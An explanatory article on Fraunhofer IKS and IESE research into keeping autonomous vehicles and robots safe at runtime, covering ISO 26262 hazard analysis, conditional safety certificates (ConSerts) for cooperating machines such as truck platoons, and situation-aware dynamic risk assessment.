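# How Fraunhofer IKS proposes to keep adaptive systems safe while they operate

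## The problem: certifying a system for situations nobody can list

Safety engineering aims to keep technical systems from harming people. In the car industry and in mechanical engineering, safety engineers traditionally do most of their work before the product ships. They list what could go wrong, build in protection, and collect evidence that the protection is enough. The Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS, near Munich, studies machines that are hard to make safe this way, such as driverless cars and mobile robots that share a hall with people. It proposes that these machines do part of the safety work themselves while they operate, within rules that engineers set beforehand.

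The institute belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large German organization for applied research, and grew out of Fraunhofer ESK, an older Munich institute that worked on embedded systems (computers built into other devices) and communication technology. It changed its name on 1 December 2019 to reflect a shift from communication technology to the reliability of complex, intelligent systems, according to Fraunhofer's *Reliability of complex intelligent systems*. Mario Trapp, a computer scientist, has led the institute since January 2018, first as acting director and then permanently from May 2019, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Mario Trapp*. He has also held a chair at the Technical University of Munich since June 2022. His deputy, Reinhard Stolle, worked on AI and autonomous driving at BMW and Argo AI and has headed the mobility business unit since December 2023,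 according to his Fraunhofer IKS profile. Fraunhofer IKS's *Engineering AI for safe systems* lists five fields of work: automation, health, mobility, quantum computing and defence. The institute opened its new building in Garching on 13 October 2026, as Fraunhofer IKS (2026) announced the next day; the 2019 plan was to finish it by 2024.

In Hengl's interview *We have to maintain a view of the overall safety concept*, Trapp explains "cognitive system", a term not common outside research, as a technical device or machine that uses AI, for example to interpret sensor data. The institute's slogan for its work on such systems is "Safe Intelligence". The institute argues that perfecting the AI in isolation does not make a machine safe, so AI, engineering methods and system architecture have to be considered together. Trapp's reason is that AI will always make more errors than conventional software,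 and other parts of the machine have to catch them.

### How design-time certification works

Design-time certification means showing that a system is safe before anyone uses it, for every situation its designers foresaw. For electronics and software in road vehicles the governing standard is ISO 26262, and its procedure begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers take a function of the car, ask how it could fail, and pair each failure with the driving situations in which it could happen. Each such pair is a hazardous event, and it receives three ratings:

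- exposure, from E1 to E4: how often the car is in that situation;
- controllability, from C1 to C3: how hard it is for the driver or other people involved to avert the harm;
- severity, from S1 to S3: how badly people would be hurt.

Together the ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must work, from A (lowest) to D (highest). The standard lists the levels in a lookup table, but adding the three ratings' digits gives the same result. A sum of ten gives D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Below seven, ordinary quality management is enough.

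The lecture slides *Resilience Revisited* (Trapp, 2025) use the example of a fault in adaptive cruise control, the system that maintains a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. The fault makes the car accelerate on its own.

| Situation | Exposure | Controllability | Severity | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, stopping at a pedestrian crossing | E4 | C3 | S2 | C |
| Highway | E4 | C1 | S3 | B |

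The driver has almost no time to react at the crossing. A crash on the highway would probably be worse, but the driver can usually just brake.

The engineers derive a safety goal, the top-level requirement, from these events. In this example, the car must not accelerate unintentionally by more than 2 m/s² for longer than one second. The goal covers both situations, so it takes the higher level, C. A safety concept then describes how the car will meet the goal. For instance, a monitor could compare the acceleration the driver asked for with the actual acceleration and cut engine power when they diverge. In the architecture, the engineers assign the resulting requirements to specific sensors, control units and software. Finally, they arrange test results, analyses and reviews as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough to sell.

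### What the worst case costs

Level B would have been enough on the highway, but the car is built to level C for all situations because the engineers cannot know at design time where it will be when a fault occurs. For a cruise control, this means some extra engineering, but in an automated car the same reasoning also affects how the vehicle drives.

Trapp illustrates this with the distance a car keeps from people and other vehicles. A conservative safety monitor enforces a worst-case minimum distance, whatever others on the road seem likely to do. Designers tend to lengthen it further by assuming the braking that passengers find comfortable instead of the hardest braking the car can manage. By his figures, assuming the hardest braking cuts the braking distance from 24.1 to 9.6 metres. Those numbers fit a car at 50 km/h. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration,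 so gentle braking at 4 m/s² gives 24.1 metres and an emergency stop at 10 m/s² gives 9.6. This is a textbook calculation for a dry road, not a measurement, but it shows how much distance a cautious assumption can add.

Rasmus Adler, who works on autonomous systems at the sister institute Fraunhofer IESE, makes a similar complaint in Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023). He argues that current methods use the laws of motion to calculate the worst that could happen and slow the vehicle accordingly. They also work poorly when risks coincide, such as when a pedestrian appears on the left and a cyclist on the right. The same text cites pilot studies by German carmakers in which passengers found automated vehicles slow and hesitant. This is weak evidence for the argument, since a car can also hesitate because its perception or planning software is immature, and passengers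 cannot tell the difference.

Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* that static methods would require assumptions so strict that nobody could develop autonomous systems at reasonable expense. In the interview with Hengl, Trapp makes a similar point with the example of a car parked in a garage, which is quite safe but of no use to anyone.

### Why an open context breaks the procedure

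Excessive caution is at least an error on the safe side. The deeper trouble starts when the list of situations is incomplete.

For a narrow task, engineers can get reasonably close to a complete list of situations. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, carried out a detailed HARA under ISO 26262 for a vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway without human supervision. The vehicle is Level 4, which means it needs no human fallback within its operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions in which it may operate. The analysis is manageable because the vehicle does one job on one kind of road. Robotaxi companies also narrow the task by confining their service to mapped districts.

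A Level 5 car would have no such limits. Fraunhofer IKS says it would drive on a four-lane highway as well as in a dense city, among road users whose behaviour nobody can foresee. This is an open context, an operating environment that developers cannot completely predict or specify. In Fraunhofer IKS's *Understanding resilience* (2022), Trapp writes that design-time certification assumes developers correctly predict, understand and specify the environment, and then build the system correctly for it. In an open context, they already fail at prediction. A situation missing from the HARA gets no rating, so it leads to no safety goal and no protection, and the finished safety case doesn't show the omission.

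The ratings also become unreliable, because controllability assumes that somebody can intervene. In the cruise control example, the highway case was given the mild rating of C1 because a driver can brake. Without a driver, the rating moves towards C3, which raises the same event from level B to level D.

*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes two more difficulties. Engineers use machine learning for tasks such as spotting a person in a camera image because nobody can write down how to do them. They therefore have no complete specification to test against and no adequate way to analyse the trained network. And when machines from different manufacturers connect and cooperate, neither side knows the other's safety properties. Existing standards give little guidance on either difficulty because their drafters wrote them for closed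 systems with little automation.

Schneider and colleagues propose, and IKS agrees, that some of the safety assessment should wait until the system is operating, because many things that are unknown during development are known later. For example, an engineer cannot know in advance whether it will be raining or whether a pedestrian will be near when a fault occurs, but the car can often detect these conditions at that moment.

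Assessing risk at runtime only partly solves the original problem, because a car can assess only the risk factors it looks for, and people choose those factors in advance. Schneider and colleagues count identifying the relevant factors, and finding a criterion that separates safe from unsafe situations, among the unsolved problems. Runtime assessment should therefore help a good deal when known risk factors combine in unforeseen ways, but much less with a kind of danger that nobody had thought of.

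### Resilience as the goal

Trapp calls the property he wants resilience. He takes the term from Jean-Claude Laprie, a researcher on dependable computing, who defined it in 2008 as "the persistence of dependability when facing changes". Fraunhofer IKS stresses that Laprie meant to include changes that nobody foresaw or could have foreseen. Trapp himself defines resilience as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts".

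Trapp's wording differs from Laprie's by including utility. Laprie's wording is about preserving something, whereas Trapp poses an optimization problem in which the goal is to maximize usefulness and safety is the constraint. Trapp argues that customers buy a machine for what it does and merely expect it to be safe.

Trapp distinguishes resilience from two older terms, reliability and robustness. Reliability mostly concerns problems inside the system, such as broken components or programming faults, whereas resilience concerns changes outside it. Robustness is closer to resilience because it means working correctly despite invalid inputs or a stressful environment. But a robust system keeps doing the same thing under harsher conditions, while a resilient one changes its behaviour when the old behaviour no longer serves its purpose. His example, borrowed from ecology, is an ant colony that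 survives in a new habitat by changing how it lives, when sticking more rigidly to its old routines would kill it.

He argued that many products already adapted in this way, but that the adaptation was embedded in ordinary program code or a trained neural network, where engineers could not control or check it. He wanted it to be an explicit, separate part of the architecture. He also opposed handing the adaptation itself to machine learning, because the neural networks of 2022 lacked a semantic understanding of the system, its goals and its surroundings, and because engineers struggle to assure the safety of anything learned. The first objection is hard to maintain about the models of 2026, but the second still holds.

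In the interview with Hengl, Trapp describes an approach with four levels. Engineers first make the AI itself as robust and explainable as they can. They then add conventional monitoring, so that the AI's output reaches the controls only after passing a check. Such checks assume the worst case, which would make the product uneconomic, so on the third level the system has to assess the current risk at runtime and adapt its safety concept to it. The fourth level is organizational. The manufacturer releases a limited version early, learns from field data and widens the scope in short update cycles. Most of the institute's distinctive research concerns the third level.

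### IKS, IESE and the LOPAAS project

Researchers use several names for nearly the same idea. Much of the work called "dynamic risk management" comes from Fraunhofer IESE, the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Kaiserslautern. Schneider and his co-authors, who all work there, present it as their institute's vision of a system that can determine its own capabilities and current situation, and so does not have to assume the worst case. IKS prefers "dynamic safety management" for a system that assesses its own safety and optimizes its performance at runtime. Fraunhofer IKS's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023) introduces another term for the part of a self-adaptive system that keeps the remaining risk acceptably low.

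The ideas overlap because Trapp worked at IESE from 2005 to 2017, for most of that time as head of its embedded systems division, before he moved to Munich. *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (Trapp, Schneider and Weiss, 2018) introduced a conceptual framework for dynamic safety management when the Munich institute was still called ESK. Schneider is also the lead author of IESE's 2024 paper. That paper, too, includes ConSerts, safety certificates whose guarantees depend on conditions that the system checks at runtime, among the building blocks of dynamic risk management. Some practical results, however, belong to only one institute, such as IESE's warehouse project with Hitachi, in which autonomous robots estimate how likely a worker is to step into their path. Adler said in 2023 that the method worked very well in such simple surroundings and that Hitachi planned to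 put it into its driverless forklifts, but that it still needed work for complex road traffic.

The two institutes worked with the University of York on LOPAAS, short for Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems. Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonomous systems require a paradigm shift in safety engineering* (2021) announced that the project began in October 2021 with 3 million euros for three years from an internal Fraunhofer programme. IESE contributed dynamic risk management. IKS worked on using trustworthy AI to recognise situations and on monitoring at runtime how uncertain that recognition is. York, which has studied software safety for more than thirty years, was to supply the safety argument. The partners were interested in robotaxis, shuttles and highway pilots, which take over the driving on well-mapped stretches of highway in simple weather. They examined their concepts on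 highway pilot scenarios.

The project closed in June 2024. The partners report in Fraunhofer IESE's *Groundbreaking safety standards for autonomous systems* (2024) that it produced a reference safety architecture, a general blueprint that manufacturers can adapt. The project also used IESE's Uncertainty Wrapper, which lets a system account for uncertainty in its decisions. The one named tool for handling uncertainty therefore came from Kaiserslautern, although the original plan had assigned uncertainty monitoring to Munich.

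Results also went into three documents: the publicly available specification ISO/PAS 8800 on AI safety in road vehicles, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI, and the German pre-standard DIN SPEC 92005 on quantifying the uncertainty of AI systems. Calling these "groundbreaking safety standards" is generous, because all three rank below a full international standard, though the German document is now serving as the basis for one. In 2021 the partners had named faster and less hesitant autonomous vehicles as their long-term goal, but their closing announcement reports no measured gain in speed and no road trial.

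## Certifying components in advance and checking their combination at runtime

The Fraunhofer researchers developed the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, for machines that connect without prior information about each other's safety properties. Engineers certify each machine before delivery but leave certain conditions open, and the machines check those conditions when they connect. Schneider and Trapp (2011) described how to write these certificates, turn them into models that a machine can evaluate, and use the models for safety checks during operation. ConSerts date from Trapp's time at IESE.

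Their standard example is a baler from one manufacturer that can control a tractor from another. The baler sets the tractor's speed and steering, and stops the tractor when a bale is full. Each manufacturer has shown that its own machine is safe, but nobody has analysed the pair, and there are too many combinations of tractors and implements to analyse them one by one.

### Guarantees, demands and runtime evidence

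Trapp (2015), in *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, treats each machine as a component that provides services to others and needs services from them. The tractor provides acceleration, for instance, and needs acceleration commands from the baler. A ConSert attaches safety statements to these services:

- A guarantee is a promise about a service that the component provides. It names the failures that the component keeps within bounds, and it carries an integrity level, such as an ASIL, that expresses how much confidence the promise deserves.
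- A demand is the same kind of statement about a service that the component needs from another machine. The tractor's ConSert could contain the demand that acceleration commands stay within 0.5 m/s² of the intended value.
- Runtime evidence is any check with a yes-or-no result that the machines carry out during operation, such as a self-test or a measurement of the delay on a radio link.

Guarantees and demands alone would not be enough, because machines that are safe individually can be unsafe together. For example, if two services back each other up but both ultimately rely on the same sensor, neither can cover for the other when that sensor fails. To detect this, each component keeps a table of what its services depend on. The machines trace these tables down the chain to list all the dependencies of each service, and the check fails if anything appears on both lists.

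For every guarantee, the engineers draw a tree of AND and OR gates with demands and runtime evidence as its leaves. The tree is a function f: {0,1}ᵏ → {0,1}. Each of the k inputs is 1 if its condition holds, and the guarantee is valid when the output is 1. Engineers can write several guarantees for the same service and rank them from best to worst. The lowest-ranked one is a default guarantee, which has no conditions and may guarantee nothing. They can also add an invariant, a set of conditions that must hold for every guarantee except the default.

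In Trapp's ConSert for a round baler, the invariant requires that the baler and tractor both comply with ISOBUS, the communication standard for farm machinery, that the baler pass a self-check, and that a further test confirm the two can work together. The best guarantee then reaches level c on agriculture's integrity scale, and the stricter level d for the danger of the baler setting a stationary tractor in motion. With only the default guarantee, nobody may use the combination where safety depends on it.

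Trapp deliberately keeps the logic this simple so that most of the safety engineering stays at design time. The machine checks which of several arguments, all written and reviewed by people, applies at the moment, and does not analyse any hazards. However, the reviewers have to assess every variant in the certificate, whereas a conventional certificate has only one.

### How machines use the certificates

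The engineers begin with an ordinary hazard analysis and safety argument. According to *Overture*, Fraunhofer IESE's introduction to an online handbook on ConSerts, they end a line of argument wherever it depends on something another system must provide, and record what is needed as a demand. Safety experts or an authorised body then check the argument by hand and issue the certificate.

When two machines connect, software first checks whether they fit together in principle. One machine must provide the type of service the other needs, and the values it guarantees must satisfy those the other demands. For example, a guarantee that a speed reading is off by at most 2 km/h satisfies a demand that it be off by at most 4 km/h.

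The next step is to check which guarantees currently hold, starting with components that need nothing from others, such as a sensor. Each component goes through its guarantees from best to worst until it finds one whose conditions hold, then passes the result to the components that depend on it. The component at the top compares the outcome with what the application requires and accepts or rejects the combination. The machines can repeat this evaluation while they work. If a piece of evidence disappears, all guarantees that depend on it, directly or through other components, stop being valid, and the system either continues at a lower level or goes into a safe state.

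All this needs little computing power. IESE ran its monitor on a 64 MHz chip with 256 kB of working memory, which it considers comparable to chips in safety-critical devices. The generated code has 150 fixed lines plus about ten for each element of the certificate, so a person can still review it. The monitor also takes a majority vote over recent readings, so that a single bad reading does not end the cooperation. This delays its response to real failures, because with three readings a failure has to show up twice before the monitor reacts.

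### Two trucks, two levels of guarantee

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, applied ConSerts to cooperative cruise control in a platoon of two trucks. A human drives the leading truck. The follower accelerates and brakes automatically, close enough behind to save fuel in the slipstream. The safety goal, rated ASIL D, is that the gap never falls below a safe distance, for which they use a formula from the chip maker Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye:

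d = v_F·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_F + a·ρ)²/(2·b_F) − v_L²/(2·b_L)

Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and ρ is the follower's reaction time. During that time the follower might still accelerate at a rate of up to a, and it then brakes at b_F or harder. The leader brakes at b_L at most. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. If the leader reports a speed that is too high, the last term becomes too large and the calculated gap too small. The follower therefore needs a limit on that error.

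| Truck | Guarantee | Conditions, all of which must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Reported speed at most 2 km/h too high | Wheel-speed measurement healthy; speed calculation from engine data healthy |
| Leader | Reported speed at most 4 km/h too high | Speed calculation from engine data healthy |
| Follower | Safe platooning with a small gap | Radio delay below 300 ms; own speed measurement healthy; leader's error at most 2 km/h |
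| Follower | Safe platooning with a larger gap | Radio delay below 300 ms; own speed measurement healthy; leader's error at most 4 km/h |

Both trucks also have a default, under which there is no platooning. If the leader's stability control fails and the wheel-speed measurement is lost with it, the leader can no longer guarantee 2 km/h, but it can still guarantee 4 km/h using the calculation from engine data. The follower then loses its best guarantee but keeps the next one, so it drops back a little and continues platooning. If the radio delay exceeds 300 ms, neither level holds and the platoon has to end. The designers made the follower responsible for overall safety because no other vehicle can automatically bring the platoon into a safe state when the link is down.

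The limits of 2 km/h, 4 km/h and 300 ms come from the paper. The distances they translate to depend on the trucks, so the figures here are only illustrative. A leader that brakes at 9.81 m/s² from 80 km/h stops within 25.2 metres. If its true speed may be 2 km/h lower than reported, the follower has to add 1.2 metres to the gap, or 2.5 metres if the difference may be 4 km/h. Losing the sensor therefore adds a little over a metre to the gap, whereas a design with a single level would have to give up the platoon or keep the larger gap all the time. The radio delay matters more, since the follower covers 6.7 metres in 300 ms. The design is a worked example from an industrial case study, and Reich and colleagues did not test it on the road.

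Each truck's ConSert is a short extract from a much larger file, the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI). *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021), first published in 2015, defined it as a machine-readable model of a component's dependability. The DDI contains the safety requirements, the argument that the component meets them, and the evidence, and the manufacturer keeps it up to date for as long as the component is in use. A common format would let suppliers pass on safety information without giving away trade secrets. A central registry would let a manufacturer check whether a new machine can safely join those already in the field. *WAP* called ConSerts an "embryonic" implementation of this idea. IESE's 2022 handbook described integrating ConSerts into the DDI framework as ongoing work.

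### Rearranging a production line

A factory that makes many product variants in small batches has to rearrange its machines often. Under the EU's Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, a manufacturer must show that a machine is safe before putting the CE mark on it. This assessment applies to a particular arrangement. A robot arm that was harmless in one place can trap a worker's hand against a conveyor in another, or swing through a gap where a fence used to be.

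Siegert, Krispin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model-based Approach for the Automation and Acceleration of the CE-Conformity Process* that the operator therefore has to assess the risks again after each modification. Experienced specialists would normally do this work while designing the machine. If the assessment shows that the modification is substantial, the result legally counts as a new machine. The whole conformity process then starts over, and the line may stand still in the meantime.

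The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, due to replace the directive in January 2027, defines the term more closely. A physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that requires new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. This wording could favour ConSerts, since engineers plan all the variants in a ConSert beforehand. An inspector would still have to accept that the planned variants cover the arrangement on the factory floor.

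Siegert and colleagues, who work at Fraunhofer IPA and the University of Stuttgart, want to speed up the assessment with a database of approved arrangements. Software searches it for arrangements with the same hazards and suggests the protective measures that worked there. In a simulation, a virtual human then enters the machine's workspace, "trying to get hurt". Because finding hazards with these tools doesn't prove that none remain, a safety expert makes the final check.

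IESE has applied ConSerts to a factory demonstrator from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, in which a robot picks parts from bins while a person brings and removes boxes. A laser scanner monitors the surroundings. The scanner's ConSert guarantees a minimum time before anybody could reach the robot, assuming that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. The robot's ConSert requires at least as much time as the arm needs to stop, and a faster arm needs longer. As an illustration, another 0.8 metres of monitored floor would give the robot an extra half second, which might be enough for a higher speed. If the engineers used a different scanner, they would need a new guarantee for it but could leave the robot's certificate unchanged. Some of the evidence is still manual, since a health and safety engineer has to approve the installation. IESE also cautions against treating its published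 risk assessment for the demonstrator as complete.

### What IKS has built for factories and mobile robots

Among the prototypes at Fraunhofer IKS that use related ideas is a small modular factory that assembles a simple product from a magazine, rings and a cap. Each station does one step, and a mobile robot carries the product between stations, so the factory can skip a step or work on several orders at once. Every piece of software has a "service contract" that lists the data and computing resources it needs. The system checks these requirements before installing the software on a computer, and again when a computer fails and the software has to move. This resembles the matching of demands and guarantees, but the contracts cover resources, not safety.

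Another IKS prototype does deal with safety. A robot arm loads a machine while people move around nearby, and an AI-based perception system determines where they are and whether they have been trained. If an untrained worker comes within the safe distance, the arm stops. For a trained worker, it only slows down, because the system assumes that this person knows how to behave near a robot. If the trained worker approaches too quickly, the system drops that assumption and adds a second, closer boundary at which the arm stops. IKS demonstrated this in a simulator but gave no figures for the productivity gained or for how often the AI mistakes an untrained worker for a trained one. That error rate matters a great deal, because such a mistake would keep the arm moving next to someone who does not know what to expect. IKS has since worked with Fraunhofer IGCV on reliable person detection in the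 PROTECT project, which Fraunhofer IKS's *Industry 4.0* lists among its 2026 work.

The work on mobile robots came closest to industry in RoboDevOps, a project with the robotics company Magazino that ran from October 2020 to September 2022. In DevOps, a software industry practice, developers and operators work closely together so that they can release updates often. This is harder with robots because their software depends on sensors, motors and the people around the robots. Magazino previously had to test updates in a specially equipped hall. The partners developed a simulation for most of these tests, so the hall was needed only for a limited number of critical scenarios. They also automated the choice of test cases, worked on ways to control which robots receive which software, and studied how to monitor robots in the field and use the results for the next update.

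Fraunhofer IKS's *RoboDevOps* calls the project a success but gives no figures for time or cost saved, and it describes Magazino's adoption of the results as a later step. *DevOps in Robotics* (2023), a conference paper with an industrial case study, also found DevOps practices beneficial, though companies may have to adapt them to their existing infrastructure. Faster testing would help anyone who has to reassess a robot after each change, but the RoboDevOps project did not produce certificates that robots evaluate themselves.

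IKS also has a framework, ResilientSOA, for updating safety-critical software more flexibly. Fraunhofer IKS's *Resilient service-oriented architectures* illustrates it with driverless transport vehicles in a warehouse. The results for factories are limited overall. None of these projects reached the point of restarting a rearranged production line on the basis of a runtime safety check.

### What ConSerts require of an industry

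Machines can match a demand with a guarantee only if their manufacturers describe services and failures in the same way. Even in farming, where ISOBUS already defines how tractors and implements communicate, manufacturers would still have to agree on what counts as a failure of each service and how to run checks that involve several machines. Trapp accepts that ConSerts cannot safely connect machines that follow different standards. IESE expects standards organizations to write the shared definitions, so competitors have to agree on them before anyone benefits.

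The engineers must also have foreseen the variants. The trucks can fall back to a limit of 4 km/h only because both certificates include that level. A leader that could guarantee 3 km/h would be treated like one that guarantees 4 km/h, so the follower would keep a larger gap than necessary. An unforeseen influence is more serious than this inefficiency, because it is missing from the tree and every guarantee would stay valid while the danger grew.

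Trust is harder to establish, because a machine that accepts another's guarantee relies on an argument it cannot inspect. Trapp's solution is runtime evidence that an accredited authority issued the certificate, and a DDI can also record how far others should trust the issuer. An accredited reviewer can still overlook a mistake, however. In an ordinary supply chain, the carmaker examines its suppliers' work and answers for the finished car. No company has that role when machines of equal standing meet in the field, and software cannot settle who is liable if someone is hurt even though both certificates were in order.

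Evidence of industrial use is limited. Schneider's thesis *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014) found the approach feasible but also reported limitations. A year later, Trapp wrote that his group had applied ConSerts successfully in several projects with industry. Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* offers companies methods, tools and software libraries, but names no customer or product. It also recommends using the same certificates during the development of products with many variants. Industry may well find this use easier to adopt, because a human expert can still check the result before the system goes into operation.

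Even with all these conditions met, ConSerts work only within an industry that has agreed on its rules. In 2025, as a thought experiment, Trapp proposed a "safety constitution" for machines from different industries that may one day cooperate without such an agreement or any central control. The name suggests a small set of principles that bind every participant. Somebody would have to translate broad principles such as "do not endanger people" into conditions that a machine can check. ConSerts are practical largely because their conditions are narrow, such as a radio delay below 300 ms.

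## Adjusting safety requirements to the current situation

ConSerts let machines adjust what they guarantee, but the application's requirements stay fixed. Dynamic safety management changes the requirements as well. A car using it would identify the kind of situation it is in and follow the safety goals and limits that matter there, instead of those for the worst situation the engineers listed. Trapp, Schneider and Weiss set out the concept in *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* and illustrated it with a single car. A year later, Weiss and Trapp presented it as a basis for autonomous systems that are safe and affordable to develop.

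### A hazard analysis that continues on the road

In his 2023 essay for Fraunhofer IKS, Trapp describes two ways a car can adjust its safety requirements. Engineers first define each operational situation by parameters that the car can check, such as the type of road. If the car can rule a situation out, it drops the safety goals that matter only there. It recalculates the limits for the remaining goals using formulas that the engineers wrote.

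Dropping a safety goal has a counterpart in ordinary hazard analysis. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that a hazardous event receives no ASIL if any of its three ratings (severity, exposure and controllability) is zero. Ruling out a situation amounts to setting its exposure to zero while the car stays out of it.

Trapp used the faulty cruise control to show how a car could do the analysis while driving. The safety goal forbids unintended acceleration of more than 2 m/s² for longer than one second. At a city pedestrian crossing, the ratings E4, C3 and S2 add up to nine, which gives ASIL C. On a highway, E4, C1 and S3 add up to eight, which gives ASIL B. A conventional design applies ASIL C everywhere. The runtime version uses the car's position, a map and an estimate of the car's motion to work out which row of the table applies, so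 on the highway it applies only ASIL B. Trapp also includes rain and speed among the conditions, and shows a milder case in which exposure stays at E4 but C2 and S1 bring the total down to seven, which gives ASIL A.

Which situation has stricter safety requirements depends on whether a driver can brake. Without such a driver, the highway requires the stricter level, D, and the car could relax its requirements only in the city.

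A lower level at runtime is useful when something breaks. Schneider and colleagues point out that a system can tolerate certain faults where the associated risk is low. If a level C monitor fails on the highway, for example, a level B backup could be enough to continue the journey, whereas in the city the car would have to switch the function off. The car can also lower the risk itself, for instance by slowing down to make a collision less harmful. A lower level at runtime does not make the car cheaper to build, because an ASIL governs how engineers develop a part and the part is already installed.

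The limits in the goal can change too. Trapp writes them as placeholders, x for the acceleration and y for its duration, and a rule calculates their values from the context. As an invented example, suppose the engineers decide that a fault may carry the car at most a distance d further than it would have travelled at constant speed. Accelerating at x for y seconds adds ½·x·y² to the distance, so the limit on duration is y = √(2d/x). Allowing one metre at a crossing gives a limit of one second, as in Trapp's goal, and allowing nine metres on a free road gives three seconds. With the longer limit, a monitor would have more time to distinguish a fault from a genuine request, so it would make fewer unnecessary cuts to engine power. A second rule would have to limit the speed gained, because after three seconds the car is almost 22 km/h faster.

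Exposure needs more care than the other ratings. An event rated E1, C3 and S3 receives only level A because the car is hardly ever in that situation. Once the car is in it, the rarity no longer reduces the risk to people nearby, so a system that rated only that moment would raise exposure to E4 and the level to D. Engineers therefore have to choose between rating exposure for the current moment and averaging it over the car's life. Trapp's example avoids this choice because both of its situations are common.

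A separate line of research also ties hazards to the current situation. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a supervisor that first identifies the operational situation and then checks for the hazards that belong to it. If it finds one, a recovery function takes over until the vehicle is safe; otherwise, the supervisor starts again. This supervisor uses the situation to choose a response to a hazard, whereas Trapp also uses it to relax requirements.

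### Partial certainty and trustworthy maps

The car will often be unable to determine with certainty which row of the table applies. Trapp handles this with fuzzy inference, a method for reasoning with statements that are true to some degree. The system gives each condition, such as "city" or "highway", a value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and combines these values using rules.

On a wide road at the edge of town, for example, the values might be 0.3 for city and 0.7 for highway. If the rules allow one second in the city and three on the highway, the weighted average is 0.3·1 + 0.7·3 = 2.4 seconds, and this limit changes gradually as the car leaves town. ASILs are harder to blend because they are discrete levels. If the city requires ASIL C, counted as 3, and the highway requires ASIL B, counted as 2, the same weights give 2.3. No such level exists, so a cautious design would round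 up to C.

Averaging makes sense when the road is something between a city street and a highway, but it is dangerous when the road is one or the other and the car cannot tell which. If a highway runs beside a city street and the car is 70 per cent sure it is on the highway, the calculation still gives 2.4 seconds. If the car is on the street, a fault of that length carries it 5.8 metres further than expected, possibly across a pedestrian crossing. The engineers would therefore have to keep the strict limit until the car has ruled out the street.

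The same example shows why the position and map data must be trustworthy. Trapp's slides give the position, the map and the motion estimate an "ASIL X", a placeholder for whatever level they need. A wrong map entry could lead the car to relax a level C goal at a crossing, removing the protection the goal was meant to provide. The information that justifies the relaxation must therefore also meet level C. Information that only makes the car more cautious needs less assurance, because an error there causes delay or discomfort. A sensible design would start from the worst case and relax the requirements only on strong evidence.

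This is expensive, because ordinary navigation maps are made for uses where an error only leads to a wrong turn. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a requirement between independent parts with lower safety integrity levels, so a camera could confirm the map data. However, a neural network usually processes the camera image, and its safety is itself hard to assure.

### Estimating what other road users will do

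A table of situations can distinguish a city from a highway, but it puts a pedestrian waiting to cross in the same row as one chatting on the pavement. *SINADRA* (Reich and Trapp, 2020), short for situation-aware dynamic risk assessment, introduced a framework that accounts for such differences. Earlier methods mostly extrapolated from how other road users were moving, while SINADRA also uses knowledge about the surroundings, such as road layout, weather, traffic rules and how road users influence one another.

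The framework stores this knowledge in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which others. Each variable needs probabilities only for the combinations of its direct influences, so the full distribution is a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | direct influences on xᵢ)

As a made-up example, suppose that 5 per cent of pedestrians at one spot step into the road. A bus is waiting across the street in 60 per cent of the cases where someone steps out, but in only 10 per cent of the others. If the car detects a bus, the probability that a pedestrian steps out rises to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.095), or 24 per cent. If there is no bus, it falls to about 2 per cent. A worst-case design would brake equally hard in both cases. SINADRA would predict the likely behaviour, project the possible paths and calculate a risk from them. The car could then adjust its speed or distance.

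Reich and Trapp outlined how engineers could build and assure such networks for different operational design domains, but reported no test results. According to Schneider and colleagues, later work produced a software tool and a method for learning the networks from data, and applied SINADRA to a smart logistics system. *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) combined SINADRA with model predictive control, in which the car repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first step of each plan. The network estimates how another road user will behave, and the planner keeps the probability of breaking a safety constraint below a chosen value. An emergency braking system takes over if the car breaks a constraint anyway, so the design does not rely on the network's estimates alone for safety.

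In *Dynamic Risk Management for Safely Automating Connected Driving Maneuvers*, Grobelna, Zacchi and colleagues (2021) studied a different source of uncertainty, the radio messages that connected cars use to agree on a manoeuvre. These messages may arrive late or not at all, so a static design has to assume very poor reception all the time. The researchers instead calculated the risk from the current uncertainty during operation, and looked for the best trade-off between safety and the functions that remain after the car reduces that risk.

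Grobelna and colleagues evaluated the method on a car overtaking on a highway. If a vehicle in the left lane approaches from behind 15 m/s faster than the overtaking car, and its last message is half a second old, it has closed another 7.5 metres since sending it. A design that always allows for a two-second delay has to add 30 metres and will reject many gaps that are large enough. Grobelna and colleagues found that their method improved utility while keeping the risk acceptable. This supports the idea for one manoeuvre and one kind of uncertainty, though a real overtaking car would also have to cope with uncertain perception and with vehicles that send no messages.

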